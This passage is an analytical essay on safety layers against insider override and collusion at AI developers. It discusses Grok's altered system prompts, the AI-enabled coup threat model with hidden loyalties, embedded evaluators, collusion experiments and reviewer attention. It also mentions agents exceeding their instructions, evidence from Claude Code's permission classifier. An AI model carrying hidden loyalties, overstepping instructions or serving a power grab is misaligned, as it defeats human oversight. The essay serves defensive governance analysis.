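### Grok's altered instructions

A problem closer to the invented company's occurred twice in 2025 at xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok. In February, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, after a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions developers give a model. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. He said xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

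In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. xAI announced that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI said this person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company did not name the person, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that it also did not explain how anyone had gained such extensive access or why the change had at first gone unnoticed.

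Whoever made the May change could edit the instructions and avoid the review, two of the layers in the table above. Users spotted the strange answers in both cases. Public scrutiny is a valuable layer because nobody inside a company can switch it off, but it catches only conspicuous changes. People who had asked about something else could hardly miss a reply about genocide. A change that weakened one chemistry instruction would affect so few conversations that users might never report it.

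xAI responded with three promises, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. Outsiders can check them only to a limited extent.

| What xAI promised in May 2025 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| To publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public can comment on each change | They can read the published text, but can't confirm that Grok is running the same text |
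| To add checks so that employees can't change the prompt without a review | Very little, because xAI did not say what the checks were |
| To have a team watch at all hours for bad answers that automated systems miss | Only whether xAI seems to react faster next time |

xAI did publish prompts. Heise online found that they consisted mainly of technical instructions for handling users' requests. The promise about reviews is harder to assess, because xAI already had a review process in May and someone avoided it. A more informative promise would have said who can still merge a change without a review, and who finds out when they do.

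xAI's own account is also the only evidence that the changes were unauthorised. There is no public evidence that a senior person ordered either of them. But if one had, the altered prompt would have looked the same to users, and the reviewers would have been working for the person who wanted the change.

### Leaders as operators

Financial auditors have long had rules for this situation. They call it management override, meaning that managers use their authority to set aside controls that otherwise appear to work. Under International Standard on Auditing 240, which covers fraud, auditors must treat override as a significant risk at every company they examine. They may judge the risk higher at one company than another, but they can't dismiss it, even if the managers seem honest or the controls look good.

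Since managers can set the controls aside, auditors must also look for signs that they have. They test individual entries in the accounts, especially late adjustments. They look for bias in figures that depend on managers' judgement, such as the amount of a loan the company expects to recover. They also ask whether large and unusual transactions had a genuine business reason.

An auditor at the invented AI company could do much the same. The auditor would collect every change to the assistant's instructions that went live during the year, match each one to a review and ask about any that had none. The auditor could also look for times when somebody relaxed the automated check shortly before a release that had been failing it. Some overrides will be justified. If a faulty filter is blocking advice about poisoning emergencies, the head of operations should remove it at once and do the paperwork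 afterwards.

The comparison with accounting has a weak point. Money that leaves a company has to go somewhere, and bookkeeping records both ends of the transfer. But a chief executive who tells the administrator over lunch to skip the review may leave no record, so the auditor would have to learn about it from one of them.

### What if leaders no longer need their staff?

The chief executive counts as a disabling group of one only if the administrator and the head of operations obey. Either could refuse, warn colleagues or resign, so the need for their cooperation is also a safety layer, although no company lists it as one.

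Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this layer from whole countries. Their summary of the report notes that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. If AI systems did their work instead, one person or a very small group might be able to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. Their argument is about AI systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

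They identify three ways this could happen. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Somebody could build a hard-to-detect hidden loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone. If an institution used copies of that system to do the work, review it and monitor it, the same loyalty would compromise all three. Finally, a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves, either because one project is far ahead of the rest or because only a handful of people inside the project have full access.

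Suppose the invented company replaces its administrator, reviewer and monitoring lead with AI agents that follow the chief executive's instructions, and gives another such agent the authority to halt. All five layers still exist, and their miss rates might fall. But the chief executive can now publish any instruction without persuading anyone, and no employee is in a position to object.

One serious objection is that a plotter would have to trust the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter remarks that if AI systems took over a country on someone's orders and then handed the power to that person, alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) would seem to be working. The risk of losing everything to the AI might deter a careful plotter who isn't sure that alignment works. But the commenter concludes that an attempted coup would probably make it very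 easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotter couldn't easily use people to control them.

Rivals are another obstacle. Armies, courts, competing companies and foreign governments may have capable AI of their own, so obedient systems are not enough to overpower them. Davidson and his co-authors partly accept this, since they treat concentration of power between AI projects as a separate risk factor. Their argument is much stronger if one project gains a long lead than if several stay close.

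A sceptic could also doubt that human cooperation was ever much of a check, since soldiers have carried out plenty of coups and the managers at Barings kept sending money to Singapore. An AI system that refused unlawful orders from anyone might be a stronger check than an employee who needs the job. This is a good point, but the system's strength as a check depends on who can retrain or replace it. If one administrator can do so on the chief executive's instructions, the refusal won't last long.

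The obvious remedy is to give more people access to a powerful system. This makes it harder for one group to monopolise the system, but it also increases the number of people who could misuse it.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument about countries is still a forecast, and it depends on capabilities and a lead that may not come about. The claim about a company is easier to accept, because staff who can refuse an order are a safeguard, and a company that replaces them with obedient software loses that safeguard even if the software is ordinary.

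### Raising the count

The invented company can make its smallest disabling group larger. The table shows the effect of four changes, separately and then together. The last column assumes all staff obey the chief executive.

| Change to the design | Smallest disabling group | If staff obey the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| The administrator loses the power to merge without review and to silence the monitor | 4 | 1 |
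| An administrator needs a second administrator's approval to alter or bypass any layer | 3 | 1 |
| The monitoring lead can also halt a release | 3 | 1 |
| An outside body can also halt a release | 3 | 2 |
| All four | 6 | 2 |

Taking powers away from the administrator separates duties and gives the largest single improvement. The inquiry into Barings called clear separation of duties fundamental to any system of control. Separating duties is difficult in a small company, where only one person may understand the software. The separation is also incomplete if the monitoring lead sees only the conversations that the administrator's software selects.

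Approval by several people can work with fewer specialists. The usual worry is that an approver will be away when needed, and how often this blocks the company depends on how the rule is written. If each administrator is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, a company that needs both of its two administrators will be unable to get approval 19% of the time. A company that needs any two of three will be unable to get it only 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a company with a single administrator. The rule doesn't help if the approvers agree to approve each other's requests without checking them.

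A company that wants several people to approve any weakening of its safeguards should also let any one of several people stop a release. An insider would then have to win over all of them to prevent a halt. The administrator must not be able to remove this power by editing the permission list, or the extra people will add no protection. Someone will occasionally halt a release by mistake, which annoys users but is easy to reverse.

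Only the outside body changes the last column, because the chief executive can direct all the staff inside the company, however carefully the company divides their duties.

### Records and auditors

A log that operators cannot edit makes a harmful change easier to trace and harder to deny, which may deter someone who expects others to read the log. It isn't in the table because it can't block the change itself. Storing the log with another department, or preferably another organisation, protects it from the people whose actions it records.

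Somebody still has to read the log. Some information about the account in which Leeson hid his losses was available in London, but nobody there analysed it. A log is also incomplete if the operator decides which events go into it. xAI's public record of prompt changes has this limitation, because xAI chooses what to publish. Even a complete log might show that an administrator skipped a review but not who asked them to.

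Outside auditors can read the logs and are less afraid of the chief executive than employees are, but they did poorly at Barings. Coopers and Lybrand, the Singapore subsidiary's auditor for 1994, judged its controls satisfactory even though the same man made the trades and ran the office that recorded them. Clarke said that judgment was not easy to reconcile with the facts. About a quarter of the bank's eventual losses also arose on a single day, too quickly for an annual audit to catch them in time.

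Accurate warnings can also fail to prevent harm. The Chartered IIA, a British professional body for internal auditors, describes how auditors at the building society Nationwide raised concerns in 2016 about customers who used personal accounts for business. By 2020 the weakness had enabled a fraud against the government's pandemic job support scheme, in which one personal account received 26 large payments. As at Barings, the auditors had found the problem, but managers were responsible for fixing it.

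### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, with what he called "employee-like access". Unlike a visiting auditor, an embedded evaluator works alongside staff and can follow decisions as they happen. Anthropic announced its first partner on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), but acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

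By late November both companies had started, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The fullest published terms are for METR at Anthropic, set out in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and for Apollo at OpenAI, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

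| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
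| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's most generous agreement is with METR. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets.

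OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's team can talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, and it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others who approach it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but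 concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge.

Restrictions on conversations matter because employees are most likely to know about an override that left no written record. They may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three safety employees before the programme began, for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, the evaluators have lost some of their best sources, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

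Outside investigators also have limited time. METR staff and another outside researcher investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The new assessments are longer, but Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

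The OpenAI assessments also mostly address dangers other than what a chief executive could order a model or an employee to do. Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, and Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar conduct. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to addressing the danger from a chief executive, because it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models.

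The published terms give evaluators no power to halt a release. Both companies also choose their evaluators, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an unequal relationship with potential conflicts of interest. In the table of layers against people, embedded evaluators would therefore be a detecting layer, and someone else would have to act on their findings. Their main power is to publish, which can alert customers, courts and legislators, who do not take orders from the chief executive. However, the September accord under which American AI companies agreed to work with outside evaluators is voluntary.

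## How well do rules that require two people hold against collusion?

If an administrator at the invented company needs a second administrator's approval to change any layer, a dishonest administrator has to deceive a colleague or persuade one to collude. How much protection this gives depends largely on how often colleagues say yes.

A two-person rule allows an action only when two authorised people take part. The crews of American nuclear missiles, for example, launch by turning keys that are too far apart for one person to reach. Separation of duties divides the steps of a task among different people. In an accounts department, one employee might choose a supplier, another approve the invoice and a third compare the payments with the bank statement.

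Both arrangements guard against mistakes and wrongdoing by one person, but they work better against mistakes. Someone who has made an honest mistake usually wants a colleague to find it and will explain the work if asked. A dishonest employee can hide the important part or ask the colleague to help. Collusion is cooperation between people whose duties were separated so that each would check the other.

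### The odds of finding a partner

Suppose two people would each take part in a wrongful act 1% of the time, independently of each other. Both would take part once in 10,000 times. But the second person usually decides after the first has asked, and refusing a colleague is harder than not starting a wrongful act oneself. If the second person agrees 30% of the time when asked, both would take part 30 times in 10,000.

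The rule is still worth having. Someone who needed no approval would go ahead 1% of the time, and the second person refuses 70% of those attempts, so the rule lowers the rate to 0.3%. A company that hires people who would almost never start anything dishonest may still have staff who agree when a colleague proposes it.

A two-person rule is weaker if the first person can choose whom to ask. Suppose a company has five reviewers who would each agree to a harmful change 30% of the time, and the author of the change asks them one after another. The chance that at least one agrees is 83%, so the rule stops only about one attempt in six.

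Two-person rules protect better against collusion when reviewers who refuse a request also report it. If nobody reports, the author can keep asking without risk. If each reviewer who refuses has a 50% chance of reporting the request, and a report ends the attempt, the author's chance of success falls from 83% to 46%, and the chance that somebody reports the author first is 54%. Many people would not ask at all with those odds, so the real benefit of reporting is probably larger. But a careful author might begin with a joke or a hypothetical question, which leaves a reviewer with little to report.

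### Conspiracy, pressure, favours and silence

The 30% in this example could cover several kinds of behaviour, which call for different remedies.

In an explicit conspiracy, the person who wrote the chemistry change tells the reviewer what it does, and they agree to release it. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, describes how a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1998, potentially enough for a bomb. The attempt failed, but Bunn and Sagan point out that many nuclear sites design their security to stop only one insider at a time. The case shows that such groups can form even among people who work with bomb material, though it can't show how common they are.

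Pressure from a superior can make two signatures reflect one person's decision, even when the two people share no plan. The head of the product team might tell the reviewer that the launch is tomorrow and that everyone is waiting for one signature. The reviewer may then sign with no idea what the change does, knowing only that a refusal would be unwelcome.

Regular partners can also drift into exchanging favours. Two engineers who review each other's work every week may each approve quickly because the other does. When one of them submits a harmful change, it gets the usual quick approval. Neither has agreed to anything dishonest, so a search of their messages would find no evidence of a plot.

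Silence is the least visible of the four. A reviewer might refuse to approve a change but tell no one about the request, or the monitoring lead might notice a suspicious approval and decide it is someone else's business. Neither takes part in the wrongdoing, but their silence can allow it to continue.

### Rolling dice with a partner

Researchers can't easily watch real conspiracies form, so they give people a chance to cheat together in a laboratory. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) used a dice game. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then rolled another die in private and reported that number too. If the reported numbers matched, each player received that many euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

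Nobody could tell whether a particular report was a lie, but honest players would match only one time in six. The table shows how often players reported a match under different payment rules. There were 20 pairs for each rule and 36 people who played alone.

| Who gained from a match | Rounds with a reported match |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 16.7% |
| Both players, equally | 81.5% |
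| One person playing both parts alone | 55% |
| First player received the full value, second player received €1 | 61% |
| First player received the full value, second player received €1 whether or not they matched | 41.5% |

When both players gained equally, half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds, which would almost never happen if they had reported their rolls honestly. Pairs also lied more than people who played alone.

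The situation in the last row is the closest to that of a reviewer on a fixed salary. The second player had nothing to gain from lying but still reported a match two and a half times as often as honest reporting would produce, so some people will apparently lie just to help someone else.

The players could communicate only through the numbers they reported, but some still managed to coordinate. In one pair, both players reported a four in each of the first five rounds. In the sixth, the first player reported another four and the second reported a six, giving up that round's money. Weisel and Shalvi interpret this as a suggestion to switch to higher numbers. If they are right, the two strangers coordinated a fraud without sending any messages that an auditor could have found.

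Other experiments have replicated the result, though the original figure looks high. Weisel and Shalvi found similar levels of lying when they repeated the experiment in Britain. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* cites another replication, by Wouda and colleagues, that found a similar but smaller effect.

### Do partners influence each other?

The most complete evidence comes from *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), which combined the results of 34 papers with 10,923 participants. In versions of the dice game where both players gained equally, second players reported a match in 52% of rounds on average.

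Leib and colleagues also found that when the first player reported the most profitable result in every round, 67.7% of second players matched every time, compared with only 25.5% when the first player did not. The experimenters had assigned the partners, so cheats seeking each other out can't explain the difference.

These figures can be used to test the product rule. About 18% of first players and 33% of second players lied in every round. If they had decided independently, both players would have done so in about 6% of pairs, but the actual figure was 12%. An increase like the thirtyfold one in the earlier example was impossible here, because a third of second players lied in every round and even perfect coordination could only have tripled the independent figure. A readiness to follow others makes a much bigger difference in a workplace where very few people would start something dishonest.

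Lying also increased as the game went on. Pairs in which the first player reported a six in the first round later gained much more from dishonesty than other pairs. Some of those sixes were genuine, so the comparison probably understates the difference between pairs that started honestly and pairs that started dishonestly.

### Can a second person make corruption more likely?

The four-eyes principle, as it is often called in Europe, requires two people to approve a decision. Jan Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with a bribery game. Participants playing officials decided whether to accept bribes, either alone or in teams of two. The teams behaved more corruptly than the individuals. In the messages between teammates, arguments about profit tended to win over concern for other people.

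The officials in Schickora's experiment discussed the bribe and made one decision together, so they resembled a small committee more than a reviewer who receives a finished change. Deciding together may make people more dishonest. On Leib and colleagues' scale, where 0% is honesty and 100% is the largest possible dishonest gain, groups that decided together averaged 50%, while groups whose members decided one after another averaged 33%. After adjustment for other differences between the experiments, the gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is a weak reason for the company to have reviewers decide before they discuss a change with its author.

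Real reviewers may be less dishonest than the people in these games, who risk no punishment and mostly take money from a research budget. In Leib and colleagues' analysis, groups in laboratories averaged 47% on the same scale, while groups studied elsewhere averaged 13%. But most of the groups outside laboratories still played laboratory games, so even the lower figure doesn't measure dishonesty at work.

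The invented company's employees could lose their jobs for colluding, and some would care about the people a weapons instruction might hurt. But a reviewer also has ties that the strangers in a laboratory lacked, such as a friendship with the author or a manager who decides on promotions. The experiments make independence a poor default assumption, but they don't give a workplace equivalent of the 30%.

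### What fraud investigators find

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey of fraud investigators by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Almost half involved more than one perpetrator.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | A quarter of cases cost less than | Median loss | A quarter of cases cost more than |
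|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

The median loss with three or more perpetrators is almost six times the median with one. ACFE suggests that this is partly because people who work together can get around more controls. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that collusion caused the larger losses. A large scheme may need several people from the start. An inflated building contract, for example, may require a manager, an accountant and somebody at the construction company. Seniority could also explain part of the difference. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees, and senior people may find it easier to recruit others.

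ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had completed between January 2024 and September 2025, so small frauds are probably underrepresented. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, as well as pairs of employees who considered a fraud but gave up because they didn't trust each other. The 49% therefore doesn't measure the share of all workplace fraud that involves collusion.

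The survey also can't show how well two-person rules work. It compares losses at organisations with and without 18 kinds of control, such as hotlines and surprise audits, but separation of duties is not one of them. Investigators named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, and a lack of controls in another 33%. The survey did not list collusion as a separate weakness, so a fraud in which two people approved each other's payments could fall under several headings.

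Accomplices were most often other employees, but suppliers and customers took part in many cases, and losses were higher when they did. When a company works out its smallest disabling group, it lists people with access to its own systems, which leaves out a supplier who has no access but can still offer an employee money.

### Choosing who checks whom

If a company assigns reviewers at random, a dishonest author can't pick a friend. In the example with five reviewers, random assignment reduces the author's chance of finding a willing partner from 83% to 30%. This works only if the author can't keep withdrawing and resubmitting the change until a willing reviewer is assigned, so a resubmitted change should go back to the same reviewer.

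Random assignment also makes it less likely that two dishonest people will be paired. If one employee in five would cooperate in wrongdoing, about 4% of random pairs from a large staff would consist of two such people. If they all sought each other out, 20% of pairs would. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* (2021), Gross and De Dreu describe an experiment that shows why this could matter. They measured how closely people followed a rule, then had them play the dice game in pairs. Leib and colleagues report that pairs of rule followers made 16% of the largest possible dishonest gain, while pairs of rule breakers made 41%.

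Random assignment can't prevent all collusion, because the strangers who cheated together in the dice games had not chosen each other either. It removes friendship and choice of partner, but people may still share an interest in cheating. A randomly chosen reviewer may also not understand the change. The invented company could draw at random from people who know the subject, but if only three employees know chemistry, the same pairs will keep meeting.

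Rotation moves people between jobs or partners after a set time, which breaks up relationships in which favours build up and lets a successor see the predecessor's records. Compulsory holidays have a similar effect because somebody else has to do the job for a fortnight. In ACFE's data, organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those without. They also discovered frauds after a median of eight months instead of twelve. But only 27% of the organisations had this control, and those that did may have been more careful in other ways. Rotating staff too often would leave the company with administrators who barely know the system.

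Neither measure helps much against a powerful manager, who can pressure whoever is reviewing. Reviewers are better protected if they report to somebody with no stake in the release. The invented company could have its reviewers report to the head of operations, so that the product team can't influence their pay or promotion. This would protect them from the head of product, but not from the chief executive.

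Pay can also discourage reviewers from rejecting a change, since those who receive a bonus when a product launches on time lose money by doing so. Weisel and Shalvi found that paying the second player a fixed amount roughly halved the number of reported matches. However, Leib and colleagues' wider analysis found no significant difference between groups that shared the gains equally and groups that did not. A fixed salary is sensible for a reviewer because it removes an obvious motive, but this evidence doesn't justify expecting a large effect.

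### Rewarding the first to report

People who conspire have to trust each other, and a company can make this harder by offering leniency to the first one who comes forward. Competition authorities do this with price-fixing cartels, where the first company to confess can escape prosecution. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first, more so in a larger group.

In an article for *Scientific American*, Leib similarly suggests that organisations forgive staff for their part in wrongdoing if they disclose it. She also recommends zero tolerance of even small deceits, so that they don't spread. The two policies can conflict, because a reviewer who approved one change under pressure and now regrets it will keep quiet if the company has a reputation for dismissing people over small lapses. The company would have to promise leniency in advance, in terms that staff believe.

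Someone could exploit a promise of leniency by recruiting a colleague and then reporting them, so the promise should not cover a person who started the scheme or forced others to join. Leniency also does little about favours between regular partners, who may not think they have anything to confess.

Leib's third suggestion is to remind groups of the harm that their lies cause. Across the experiments that she and her colleagues combined, groups lied less when a third party would suffer. But this result came from games in which the members decided at the same time. When they decided one after another, as an author and a reviewer do, harm to others made no significant difference. Reminding reviewers about the victims of misuse takes little effort, but the company shouldn't count it as a safety layer.

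### Whistleblowers as a safeguard

Most of the people who could expose a collusive scheme are not part of it. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees. Staff reporting is therefore one of the best-supported safeguards against collusion, although the figure doesn't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

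It is harder to say what encourages people to speak. Employees with fraud training were only about 1.2 times as likely as those without it to submit a useful tip, after allowing for how common training was in ACFE's survey. ACFE states that they were more than twice as likely, based on the 71% of employee whistleblowers who had received training. But 67% of the organisations surveyed trained their employees, so most whistleblowers would have had training even if it had no effect.

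Whistleblowers who did not use a hotline or another formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, but that doesn't help a reviewer whose supervisor demanded the approval. The invented company needs a reporting channel that bypasses anyone a report might accuse and ideally leads outside the company.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, protects some employees of AI developers who use such channels. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish these employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it on the investigation, and share reports with their directors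 and senior officers, except anyone accused in the report.

The protection for reports of danger is valuable because a dangerous decision may be legal. Employees in California were already protected when they reported suspected crimes and other legal breaches, but someone who warned about a reckless yet legal release had less protection. The European Union's AI Act instead extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act.

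SB 53 covers only part of what the invented company would need. Its special protection is for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A reviewer of safety instructions might qualify, but an engineer who overheard the plan might not. The danger must also be very large. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Reporting help with making weapons could therefore be protected, but reporting a habit of approving colleagues' changes unread probably would not be, unless the habit also broke the act.

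An employee who loses a job for speaking up may also spend years proving that this was the reason. OpenAI and two of the safety employees it fired already disagree about why they were fired. Even an anonymous channel offers limited protection when only two people are involved. Whoever wrote the chemistry change will know who reported it if they asked only one reviewer for help.

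## Why do human reviewers miss what they are there to catch?

Most reviewers don't want to help anyone cheat, but even an honest reviewer at the invented company can look straight at the chemistry change and approve it. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake mainly in people who search images for weapons or tumours. Reading a change to a text is a different task, so their figures don't apply to the company. But the company's reviewers also do repetitive work in which the thing they are looking for is rare.

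### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task much like screening luggage. They varied how often a picture contained a tool.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Share of tools that people missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The usual explanation is that after seeing many pictures without a target, people stop looking sooner and answer "nothing there". That answer is nearly always right when targets are rare, so experience encourages the habit. Eye-tracking studies have since found that people often never look directly at the rare targets they miss. When they do look at one, they are more likely to dismiss it than if such targets were common.

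Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many of these misses are hasty responses. Someone who has pressed the same key hundreds of times may press it again before they have finished looking, and then realise the mistake. Misses fell sharply when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. The invented company could easily catch slips by adding a short delay between approval and release, but this wouldn't help a reviewer who never noticed the problem.

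Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. WBUR (2011) describes an experiment in which radiologists missed 12% of cancers when they read 100 cases in one sitting, half of them with cancer. They missed 30% when the same cases appeared among their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare. Wolfe warned that many of the cases were difficult, so 30% is not the radiologists' normal miss rate. The gap between the two rates is more informative because the cancers were the same.

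The rarity of each *kind* of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to see, but the result suggests that a reviewer who often rejects changes for clumsy wording could still be poor at noticing a weakened weapons instruction.

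Suppose a reviewer at the invented company reads 40 changes a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer will see a harmful change about once every 25 working days. If the company tests its reviewers on a set in which half the changes are harmful, it will measure their performance on an easier job. Wolfe's volunteers would have missed 7% of the harmful changes on such a test and 30% at work.

### Wandering attention

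Long runs of harmless cases are also boring. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search for a letter T among letter Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else.

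People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for more than half of the difference in accuracy between rare and common targets, which surprised Dewis and colleagues. The evidence relies on participants' reports of their own thoughts, and the study did not control whose minds wandered or when. Participants were also doing a tedious task at home for £12. A reviewer who cares about the outcome might concentrate better, at least at first.

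If the finding holds, the company can't judge reviewers' attention by how long they take. People who give up early answer quickly, but the participants whose minds had wandered took longer to decide that nothing was there. A reviewer who keeps a change open for ten minutes may be studying it or thinking about something else.

### Habituation to prompts

People also become less attentive when they answer the same question repeatedly. Claude Code is an Anthropic tool in which an AI agent writes and runs software on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked the user's permission before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and calls the loss of attention from repeated approvals "approval fatigue". The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the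 default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands, and reviewers who reject 3% are mostly rejecting harmless ones. To find out whether reviewers notice danger, someone has to show them a command known to be dangerous.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In the experiment it published in August, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

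The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", an automated check that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
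|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's detection rate did not change. Habituation and wandering attention could each explain the decline. Part of it could also come from differences between testers, since those who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50.

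The 13.6% detection rate may not hold for reviewers in general. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may reasonably not have cared about a command that would delete a stranger's test files. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it published the result in an announcement that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have had a 100% detection rate.

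In Anthropic's other tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

Those 52 cases are also evidence in favour of human review. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so people working on real systems do sometimes stop an agent that goes too far. The collection can't show how often they fail to, because it couldn't include actions that nobody noticed.

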